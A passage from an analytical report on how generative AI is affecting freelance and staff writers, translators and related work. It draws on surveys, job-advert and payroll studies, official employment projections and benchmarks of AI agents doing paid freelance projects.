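| ITI, August–September 2024 | Members of the institute | 381 | 66% intended to stay in the profession for at least five years |
| ELIS Research, 2025 edition | Anyone in the industry | 654 freelancers | 23% were considering giving up freelance work |
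| Bowker and Rodrigues, November–December 2025 | About 2,750 members of Quebec's association, by email | 175 completed (6%) | 29% of 197 were thinking of leaving because of AI |

With response rates this low, the results depend heavily on who chose to answer. If translators who had lost work were twice as likely as others to complete the Society of Authors' survey, the 36 percent among respondents would correspond to 22 percent of all translators. If they were three times as likely, it would be 16 percent. In Quebec, 58 translators said they were thinking of leaving, about 2 percent of the association's members. The true share is surely higher, but the questionnaire took around 45 minutes, and people with strong feelings about AI had more reason to finish it.

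Surveys can also understate the loss of work. Translators who gave up in 2023 have probably let their membership lapse and won't receive the questionnaire. Few newcomers take part either. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents had more than 20 years' experience, and only four had two years or less. Upwork's entry-level posts have fallen faster than its other posts, so the surveys may be missing the people whose work is most at risk.

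Researchers can address some of these problems by linking surveys to official records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to employment records. This let them check whether people who used AI, or whose employers encouraged it, went on to earn less. None of the four translator surveys allows this check.

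Even if accurate, the 36 percent figure is the share of translators who had lost any work, not the share of work lost. If each of those translators had lost a quarter of their income, translators as a group would have lost 9 percent. Respondents also had to judge the cause themselves, and clients who stop sending work rarely explain why.

The Society of Authors' survey dates from January 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, but the society was still using its figures in June 2025. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that the society launched a campaign for human translators that month, citing the finding that 43 percent of translators had lost income because of AI. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives the same 43 percent, and the same 36 percent for lost work, in an account of a report by British trade associations.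 It describes the lost work as "cancelled or redirected commissions," so a reader could easily think the figures came from a second survey.

These surveys are more useful as evidence of how the work is changing. In the European survey, companies and freelancers both reported using machine translation for more than half of their professional translation work. The freelancers complained that clients were replacing human translation with cheaper post-editing, and most of the Quebec translators who gave an opinion agreed that their own work had shifted toward post-editing.

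In the British survey, translators who worked more for direct clients, rather than through agencies, reported better control over their work and fairer pay, though happier translators may also be better at finding direct clients. Only a quarter of all respondents thought their pay was fair for their experience. Translators who dealt with unclear post-editing rates, or had no say in how agencies organized the work, were more likely to consider leaving. These findings fit the falling rates that translators described to the Financial Times.

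The Quebec survey also found early signs of a problem for training. Of 48 respondents in a position to supervise student placements, 13 said AI had made them unwilling to do so and another 10 said it had made them less willing. The group is too small for the exact shares to mean much, but established translators who feel insecure may stop training their successors before AI has taken over the successors' work.

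Novelists' losses seem to come partly from other kinds of writing. In November 2025, the University of Cambridge announced research with hundreds of people in British fiction publishing, under the headline that half of UK novelists believed AI was likely to replace their work entirely. SocPortal's *One in two British novelists believe AI could completely replace writers*, a short news report, adds that 39 percent said they were already losing income to AI, for example because they were getting less of the copywriting and translation work that helped support their fiction. These writers may never have used Upwork, and if they now write fewer novels because they have less income to support them, that loss will not appear in any count of copywriting jobs.

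Novelists know their readers but have no special knowledge of how AI will develop, so their view of which books are most at risk is more informative than the belief that AI will replace them altogether. They named romance most often, and 66 percent said its authors were especially vulnerable. This fits Harlequin's decision about its French translations.

### Freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya

Most of these surveys cover writers and translators in rich countries, but many of the freelancers who compete with them live elsewhere and charge less. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, recruiting them through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Nine worked in marketing and writing, and 25 of the 30 were students.

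Twenty-one of the freelancers used generative AI in their own work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of those 16 thought it was mainly replacing others, such as beginners, people who don't update their skills, or freelancers in other fields. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind." Each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but competitors and clients use it too, so the work looks easier and its price falls.

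The interviews show how prices can fall before AI does any of the work. A freelancer who handled search optimization and social media said clients who offered her less told her, "I can do this with AI, too." A client who then hires her may not have used AI at all, and platform data would show an ordinary contract at a lower rate. Only three people directly described pressure on prices, two of them in marketing and writing, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

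One participant had moved from graphic design to academic writing because AI had taken so much of the basic design work. Moves like this increase competition for writing jobs, although Liu and colleagues found that the successful moves on the platform they studied were mostly into programming.

Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi between January and July 2024 and interviewed 20. Writers were the most worried about losing work to AI. They averaged 2.44 on a scale from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned), compared with 2.00 for software and web developers, 1.76 for virtual assistants and 1.28 for transcribers. These averages come from only 41 people, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

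Latif had also built a model of how vulnerable each occupation was, in which writers ranked as the least vulnerable. The model splits writing into nine tasks and uses GPT-4's scores, adjusted by Latif, to estimate how far AI could take over or assist with each one. It also counts as a benefit the time AI saves freelancers on unpaid tasks, such as searching for jobs and pitching to clients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more vulnerable, writing scored 0.05 and software and web development 0.37. Within writing, proofreading scored 0.90 and drafting only 0.09.

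The writers' own ranking fits the platform evidence better. Clients had already cut back on short, standard texts, which mostly involve drafting, while Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in posts for editing. The gain credited to unpaid work is also doubtful. Pitching twice as fast gives a writer an advantage only if her competitors don't speed up too, and clients already receive many AI-written proposals.

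The two studies asked different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether freelancers who use AI are more or less worried. In Nairobi, those who used AI least were the most concerned about losing work, though the relationship was weak and only marginally significant. In Bangladesh, 13 of the 21 AI users said that it was replacing freelance work, compared with 3 of the 9 others. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can see it replacing freelance work and still feel safe herself, if she thinks that it is mainly replacing other people.

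In Nairobi, 79 percent of respondents were confident they could find other work if AI replaced part of their job, but that confidence may not last. One of them, a developer whom Latif calls Theo, said in March 2024 that writing work had dropped at first, but clients had come back for people who could edit and correct AI text. He also said AI was making everything easier. By the end of September, he was struggling to find development work and was considering moving into video editing and marketing.

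## Writers on staff: job adverts, payrolls and official counts

Staff jobs change more slowly than freelance contracts. If AI is reducing the number of staff writers, the effect should appear first in job adverts, then in payrolls and last in official counts. So far all three show less change than the freelance platforms do. Most of the evidence also covers broad groups of office workers, very few of whom are writers.

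### Fewer adverts or different skills

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, studied how AI affects the number of jobs employers advertise and the skills they ask for. Their data cover nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, according to *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article about the research republished by SUFE, a Shanghai university. Employers posted fewer adverts and asked for fewer skills in jobs made up of structured mental tasks, which AI can automate. In jobs where people work with AI, they posted more adverts and asked for more skills.

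By contrast, the remaining automation-prone posts on the freelance platform that Demirci and colleagues studied listed slightly more skills. The two results may be compatible, because a freelance post covers one project and a staff job covers many tasks. When clients stop posting the simplest projects, the average freelance post becomes more complex. An employer, however, can keep a staff job and drop proofreading from its requirements because software now does it. Requiring fewer skills may lower pay, since more people can then do the job.

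The skills employers want can also change without becoming simpler. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that employers in China have shifted toward broader skills, such as creativity and problem-solving, and away from documentation and design. For a staff writer, this would mean spending less time drafting and more time deciding what to write.

Studies that test only whether adverts fell more in occupations exposed to AI have found little evidence that they did. Using adverts from the data company Lightcast, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that hiring had slowed overall since ChatGPT's release, but they didn't regard the adverts as strong evidence of an effect of AI (*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, 2026). Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant response to generative AI in either adverts or layoffs in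 exposed occupations. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, however, the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

These studies may find so little because exposure scores don't distinguish substitution from augmentation. If adverts fall by a fifth in half of the exposed occupations and rise by a fifth in the other half, the average change is zero. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), a World Bank study of 285 million US adverts, addresses this problem by comparing occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in how easily it could replace the worker. Like the labels that Teutloff and colleagues gave to freelance work, this method depends on judging correctly which jobs AI can replace.

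The split between automation and collaboration doesn't rule out every other explanation either. Zakerinia and colleagues found the largest cuts in finance and technology, which had reasons to hire less after interest rates rose in 2022. None of these studies reports a separate result for writers, so any of their results could hide a fall in adverts for copywriters.

Adverts also record only what employers say they want when they start hiring. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* cautions that they don't directly measure the work people do inside firms. A publisher that stops advertising for a web editor may have given the work to ChatGPT or to another editor on its staff.

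### Young workers in American payrolls

Payroll records show who holds a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms employing more than 26 million people. One reason they give for preferring payrolls to job adverts is that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

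Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using the β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracked employment in each group by age:

| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
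| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with employment of other young workers, it would have grown to 110, so it was 19 percent lower than it would have been (89 / 110 ≈ 0.81). The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers in exposed jobs.

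The gap comes from hiring rather than layoffs. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay changed little for both new hires and people who stayed.

The gap correlates with how people use AI as well as with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to measure how often users in each occupation handed over a whole task and how often they worked on it with the model. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of tasks handed over. Working with the model had no significant effect on their employment, and was associated with slight growth for workers over 40.

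### Interest rates, tech jobs and education

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, challenged the study's first versions, and higher interest rates are one of the other explanations they raised. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added controls for this and for several other explanations. The table shows how much worse employment of 22-to-25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

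| What the regression controls for | Gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last figure isn't statistically significant, and the one above it is only marginally so.

Controlling for interest rates makes no difference because the most rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods. It could miss a company that reacted to higher rates by cutting its marketing team, the case that matters most for staff writers.

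The tech downturn can't explain much of the gap either. In a slightly different sample, the gap is 19.3 points, and it falls to 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. Leaving out technology firms also removes newspapers, book publishers and broadcasters, which share their industry code, so the result doesn't depend on the media industry.

Education is a more serious problem. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and it is unclear which figure is better. AI may be especially good at tasks that draw on what colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. But the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. This is hard to settle with the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. In occupations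 where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. Most staff writing jobs are in that group. Young editors have probably had a hard time finding jobs since 2022, but so have young graduates in less exposed work.

A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt exposed occupations more, because people usually enter them at 22 or later, after a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

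The timing only partly fits AI as the cause, because the gap was already moving before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs for young people did 13 points better than other jobs early in the pandemic and had lost that advantage by late 2022. They then lost about 17 points more, so a return to normal doesn't explain the whole fall. A brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, calls the early timing somewhat surprising because AI models could do so little in 2022. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of the criticism and attribute some of the earlier fall to other causes. When they control for everything that affects a whole firm at once, the decline becomes significant only in 2024.

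The estimates vary with the method and the data source. ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of workers, and the researchers fill in many of these from the same person's records in other months. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent with this step and by 8 percent without it. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. These sectors employ many staff writers, so the disagreement elsewhere matters less for writers than for the economy as a whole.

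The gap also tends to be larger in states where people use Claude more. In the states with the highest use, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, but states that use Claude heavily may also have large technology industries.

### How many of these workers are writers

The ADP study contains very little about writers in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the 50 largest occupations in each fifth by exposure, and the list for the most exposed fifth includes marketing specialists and public relations specialists, but no writers, editors or reporters. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, has separate charts for software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides.

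By a rough calculation, writers could have had little effect on the totals. The US had about 238,000 staff jobs for writers, technical writers, reporters and editors in 2023, according to official figures, or roughly 0.15 percent of payroll jobs. The dashboard's sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022. If writers appear in it in proportion, it includes about 7,000 of them, about 500 of whom are aged 22 to 25. Even if all 500 had lost their jobs, employment of young people in the two most exposed fifths would have fallen by about 0.3 percent, compared with the 11 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The study is evidence about entry-level office work, and its results would look the same whether young writers had done much worse than other office workers or slightly better.

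### Journalists and marketing staff in Denmark

Denmark offers a more direct test, because Humlum and Vestergaard linked employment records to a survey that includes journalists and marketing professionals. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) reports the latest results. The researchers invited 115,000 people to take the survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 did, from 7,000 workplaces. Their pay and hours records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

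The study compares people who use AI chatbots at work with people in the same occupation who don't, before and after November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users about 4 percent more. Both groups already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so a comparison at a single date would have been misleading.

Since then, pay and hours have changed no differently for users than for non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The 2025 version of the paper ruled out effects larger than 1 percent, so the update is a little less precise but reaches the same conclusion. Even people who use chatbots every day, or who say they save more than an hour a day, have seen no change in pay.

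The result is similar for workplaces. About 43 percent of workers had employers who encouraged them to use AI, and total hours at these workplaces changed no differently from hours elsewhere. Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including marketing. If adopting AI were the cause, the decline should be larger where employers encourage its use. The estimates imply that adoption lowered the early-career share of jobs by at most 0.14 percentage points. The total fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption could explain at most about a quarter of it.

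The study found no significant effect on pay, hours or early-career jobs in separate analyses of journalists and marketing staff. But it averaged about 2,300 respondents per occupation, so the margins of error are wide, and a loss of several percent among journalists could easily go undetected.

The study may also miss losses that affected users and non-users alike. If most newspapers took on fewer trainees because they expected AI to improve, those that encouraged chatbots would look no different from those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such hiring freezes may partly explain the fall in early-career jobs. They argue that any wider effects on pay and hours must have been small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. They also drew the sample from people who held these jobs in 2024, so it excludes companies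 that had already closed their content teams.

With controls for firm-level changes, the American decline becomes significant only in 2024, when the Danish records end. The Danish results are strong evidence about the first two years of ChatGPT, but they do not cover 2025 and 2026.

The work itself did change in Denmark. Marketing staff described new tasks, such as prompting AI for product descriptions and social media posts and revising what it produces. Across all 11 occupations, about 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or making sure that its use followed the rules. This work is close to post-editing, but a staff writer who starts correcting AI drafts keeps the same salary, while a freelance translator who moves to post-editing often gets a lower rate per word.

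*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), an American study of firms, reaches a different answer. It used résumés to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its operations. Employment of junior staff at these firms then fell sharply compared with other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts capture the use of general tools like chatbots, since a company can use ChatGPT without hiring anyone to install it. But a firm that hires specialists has probably gone further than one that only encourages staff to use ChatGPT, so both results could be right. Firms that hire AI specialists also differ from others in many ways, as did the heavy AI spenders in the Ramp data, whose headcounts grew.

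### Official counts of writers

Counts from employers cover only staff, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds the self-employed for its projections. The projections below are from the 2024–34 round, as given in O\*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* for writers and O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* for technical writers:

| | Staff, 2023 | Staff and self-employed, 2024 | Projected, 2034 | Openings per year |
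| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | 49,000 | 135,400 | 140,300 (+4%) | 13,400 |
| Technical writers | 48,000 | 56,400 | 56,900 (+1%) | 4,500 |

The first two columns, though a year apart, suggest that nearly two thirds of writers and authors work for themselves, compared with about 15 percent of technical writers. The 4 percent growth projected for writers is therefore mostly a forecast about self-employed people and isn't good evidence that staff jobs are safe. The projection for technical writers, who are mostly staff, is almost flat.

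In its latest projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects little or no change in employment in media and communication occupations from 2025 to 2035. This group also includes photographers and public relations specialists. The Bureau expects the whole economy to add 5.9 million jobs over the same period (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

Exposure scores suggest a much bleaker future. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) ranks editors second and technical writers fourth among 923 occupations by how easily AI could automate them. Neither this ranking nor the Bureau's projections measure actual employment. The Bureau's forecast of translator numbers for 2026, for example, now looks too high.

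Employment in journalism was falling long before generative AI, which makes AI's effect on it harder to measure. US newspapers lost more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, as readers and advertisers moved online. If the number of reporters falls again in the next few years, comparing reporters with an occupation that had been stable would make AI appear responsible for a decline that was already under way.

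### Why staff jobs change slowly

The difference may mostly be that generative AI affects staff writers later than freelancers, or staff may be permanently safer. The way employers organize writing work gives reasons to expect either outcome.

One reason is that a staff job combines many duties. Suppose a staff writer spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week drafting, and AI cuts drafting time by 40 percent, as in Noy and Zhang's trial. That frees 6 hours, or 15 percent of the week. At the median pay for media and communication workers, $74,250 a year, that time is worth about $11,000 a year, but the employer saves the money only if it can cut a job. Three such writers would together free 18 hours a week, which is less than half of one full-time job.

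Actual savings may be much smaller than in the example. The 2025 version of the Danish study found average time savings of 3 percent, or a little over an hour a week. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly conclude that traditional companies often change little about how they organize work, even when individuals become more productive.

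Notice periods and severance pay also slow job cuts in many countries, but they can't explain the Danish results, because Danish employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones.

Employers can reduce their staff without dismissals by not replacing people who leave, but this takes years. About 4,450 of the 4,500 annual openings for technical writers replace people who leave the occupation, or 8 percent of technical writers. If employers filled only half of the openings, the number of technical writers would fall by about 4 percent a year and take four years to fall by 15 percent. Writing posts on freelance platforms fell by more than 15 percent, relative to other work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Hiring of technical writers would halve at once, however, which would mostly affect people trying to get their first job. In practice the number of technical writers could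 fall even more slowly, because people tend to stay in their jobs when few employers are hiring, as workers in the ADP data have done since 2022.

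## What the writing market can tell a forecaster

Freelance writers lost work early and quickly, so their market might preview what AI will do to other jobs. Upwork says its data offers early indicators for full-time employees as well as freelancers (Axios, *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, 2025). Siddiq and Zhang also expect a freelance platform to react relatively quickly, partly because clients there choose among many people who could do the same job.

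SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), a blog post about that study, argues that the same change is already visible in hiring around the world, citing a report by the consulting firm PwC on more than a billion job adverts. Since 2021, advertised salaries have risen by 37 percent in jobs where AI takes over the routine tasks and by 26 percent in jobs where it takes over the expert ones. But the number of adverts in the second group was still growing, whereas writing posts on Upwork fell by about a third in 2025 alone.

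To apply findings about freelance writing to the rest of the economy, a forecaster has to assume that freelance platforms represent the whole occupation, that AI affects salaried jobs the way it affects individual projects, and that other work resembles writing. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two hold.

### From platforms to the occupation

Suppose that platforms carry a tenth of all paid writing and that writing work there falls by 30 percent. This is only an illustration, because the true share is uncertain. The total change depends almost entirely on the other nine tenths:

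| Change in writing bought elsewhere | Change in all paid writing |
| --- | --- |
| +3.3% (the lost platform work moved elsewhere) | none |
| None | −3% |
| −10% | −12% |
| −30% | −30% |

Translation gives a rough idea of how far marketplace figures can differ from occupation-wide ones. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release, while the official US count of translators and interpreters fell by about 6 percent between 2023 and 2025. A forecaster who applied the marketplace figure to the whole occupation would have predicted a loss eight or nine times too large.

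The official count includes interpreters, so it probably understates the damage to translators. But the marketplace figure isn't typical, because platforms attract clients who buy small amounts. A bank that needs its annual report in three languages is more likely to go to an agency, where AI may reduce the rate per word before it reduces the number of translators.

### From separate projects to jobs

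A staff job is harder to replace than a project because its tasks depend on one another. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify tasks by how much knowledge they take, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context they need. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. Few freelance writing projects would count as complex, because a client hiring a stranger has to separate the task from other work, state the goal and supply the facts. The resulting brief contains most of what an AI model would need in a prompt.

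An employer usually hasn't written down what its staff writer knows. Suppose she takes three hours to write the company newsletter, and a model can draft it in a minute. If she needs two hours to explain to the model which customers have complained, what the lawyers will allow and what the director promised last week, AI saves less than an hour, and the company still needs someone who knows those things. If the same facts are in shared files that the model can search, explaining might take ten minutes. The time saved could therefore depend as much on how well a company keeps its records as on how well the model writes.

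Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilot, which makes pilots more valuable. When a machine can easily replace a person, even a small improvement in the machine can shift a lot of work to it. Writing product pages is more like the cashier's job. Staff writers do some work of each kind, which helps explain why employers have changed headcounts so slowly.

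A job can also lose tasks without anyone deciding to automate it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that 43.5 percent of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks involved work that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's. Marketing tasks were among those that spread most widely. If a sales manager writes her own brochure, the copywriter in the marketing department loses a task, and the company may eventually need fewer copywriters. The messages don't show whether the sales manager would otherwise have asked the copywriter or gone without the brochure.

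### From writing to other work

Mistakes may cost much more in some documents than in others. Suppose a model saves $70 per document but makes a serious error in one document out of 200 that a professional would have avoided. If the error costs $20 to fix, as it might on a kettle's product page, errors add an average of 10 cents per page. If it costs $50,000, as it might in a supply contract, they add an average of $250 per contract, which is more than the $70 saved, so the client is better off paying a person.

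Checking the work would reduce that risk, but some kinds of work are much easier to check than others. A shop owner can tell whether a product page is good enough by reading it. Checking a tax return or a structural drawing takes mostly the same skills as producing it, so a client who replaced the expert with AI would still need to hire one to check the work.

Sometimes the law requires, or the client wants, a person to take responsibility. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, gives the example of court reporters. Some measures put them among the five occupations most exposed to AI, yet most jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript. Richmond points out that this requirement protects the role more than the number of people in it. A law firm will still need lawyers to answer for its advice, but it will need fewer of them if each can handle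 more cases and lower prices don't bring in enough new clients. Similarly, agencies still use people for legal translation but pay them lower rates.

By these tests, the work most similar to writing product pages is work like building simple web pages, making basic graphics, entering data and answering routine customer emails. Auditing and structural engineering are much less similar, even though a language model can help with many of their tasks.

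### How well the 2023 scores predicted the losses

The exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* make it possible to check what someone could have predicted in 2023. The table uses the version that Siddiq and Zhang applied to Upwork:

| Work | Score | Early fall in posts, relative to manual-intensive work | Outright fall in Upwork posts, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 0.80 | not studied | −20% |
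| Copywriting and blogs | 0.62 | −30% (all writing) | −32% (all writing) |
| Software development | 0.05 | −21% | −27% (IT and networking) |
| Graphic design | 0 | −17% (with 3D modeling) | no figure |

The Decoder reported the early falls from a study by Demirci and colleagues, and 虎嗅网 reported the 2025 figures from Vollna's counts. The IT and networking category is only a stand-in for software development, which Upwork lists separately.

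The scores correctly predicted that writers and translators would lose freelance work, but they missed the losses in software and design. This is partly because this version of the scores doesn't count tasks that need extra software built on top of the model, and coding tools are software of that kind. Counting those tasks at half weight would probably have improved the forecast for software. Design lost work to image generators, which the scores left out. The scores were also a poor guide to the size of the losses, since translation had the highest score of the four categories but the smallest fall in 2025. By then, posts were falling in nearly every category on Upwork, so the scores could no longer be used to tell which categories would gain and which would lose.

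The effects of generative AI differed within programming, according to two university summaries of the study by Teutloff and colleagues. University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that demand for simple programming fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, along with demand for translation and copywriting. Oxford Internet Institute's *The winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market* adds that clients wanted fewer novices in work like coding, where AI complements experts. A forecaster who predicted that short, simple projects would decline first in every field would have done better than one who ranked occupations by exposure.

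That rule has held up since. Entry-level posts on Upwork have fallen faster than other posts, and even for new AI-related projects in IT and networking, clients asked for expert-level experience nearly half the time, according to 虎嗅网.

The freelance losses have been a much worse guide to job losses in general. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) found that unemployment since early 2024 has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those OpenAI considers most at risk. Employers have also overestimated the speed of change. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier round, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, while in the later one 14 percent said it had and two thirds reported little or no change. The comparison is rough because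 the respondents may not be the same people.

Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarizes an international survey in which 78 percent of firms used AI but reported close to zero net effect on employment over three years. Executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

### AI agents on paid freelance projects

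The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI can do freelance work other than writing. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total. Scale AI says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The Center's list of fields includes architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps, but not writing, so the index covers the kind of work that the writing market is supposed to help predict.

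An AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out a series of steps by itself, gets the client's brief and files and does the whole project alone. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether it is at least as good. The scores below come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last column converts them into projects:

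| Model | Projects passed | Out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported a slightly higher first score for Fable 5, 16.1 percent, because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. That is 35 passes, so the final figure implies that the model passed about three of the other 22. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would run from about 11 to 20 percent. Fable 5 still had the top score on September 7, according to Yanakiev (2026), in *Can AI agents replace freelancers*, though Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the best current model may well do better.

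Some of the improvement comes from how the Center ran the newer models. It gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software, and a second agent that criticized its work and sent it back for revision. It also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. If Fable 5 had used the whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average project's value of about $600. The real cost was lower, because the Center set the limit so that few projects would reach it. But for now, a client who tried AI on every project would pay for a lot of failures and would still have to check the work to find them.

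Flaws in AI work can be hard to find. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. Flaws are easier to spot in product pages, so clients could replace writers with less risk than they could replace architects.

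Agents were about as likely to pass projects that take a professional a long time as projects that take less. On freelance platforms, however, short writing jobs disappeared first. This may be because short texts were easy to brief and check, rather than because they were short. If so, long projects with a clear brief and an obvious right answer are also at risk.

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole professions, because the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. If an agent passed all 240, clients who could write a clear brief would no longer need a freelancer for that kind of work. But that would be little evidence that AI could replace an architect who spends months finding out what the client wants and persuading the city to allow it.

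But freelancers may lose work to AI even when agents score low on complete projects. Posts for graphic design and 3D modeling had already fallen by mid-2023, more than two years before the best agent could pass 2.5 percent of projects. Clients evidently didn't need an AI that could match a professional on the whole job. Some probably accepted a worse logo for almost nothing, and others used AI for part of the work and did the rest themselves. Yanakiev also reports Upwork's finding that pairing an agent with a human expert raised completion rates by up to 70 percent. That could mean more work for experts or fewer experts per project, depending on how much more clients buy.

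Researchers have also simulated a market in which AI agents compete with each other. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a model of a platform like Upwork in which agents either bid for jobs or spend the round training. The platform picks winners by a formula that gives 60 percent of the weight to reputation and 40 percent to price:

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget ÷ bid)^0.4

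An agent with a reputation of 0.6 that bids 55 percent of the budget scores about 0.93, so it usually beats a better agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids 90 percent and scores about 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the largest market share, won with low bids, averaging 55 percent of the budget on the jobs it won. Agents undercut each other and trained less when they could see the previous round's winning prices, and they trained more when pay depended on quality.

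Because agents can take several jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work. A wider variety of jobs reduced this concentration.

These results resemble the growing importance of price on Upwork, but they can't confirm it. No people compete in the simulation, and a formula with an assumed 40 percent weight on price stands in for the clients. Chiu and colleagues say they aren't trying to simulate a complete labor market. A forecaster could infer that a platform's rules affect how far prices fall, so rates on Upwork and at translation agencies may not fall together.

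### Forecasts of wider automation

OpenAI's framework is one attempt to go beyond exposure scores. Richmond sorts 921 US occupations, covering about 148 million jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the work needs a person, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed:

| Group | Share of jobs |
| --- | --- |
| Higher risk of automation | 18% |
| Will reorganize, possibly with fewer workers | 24% |
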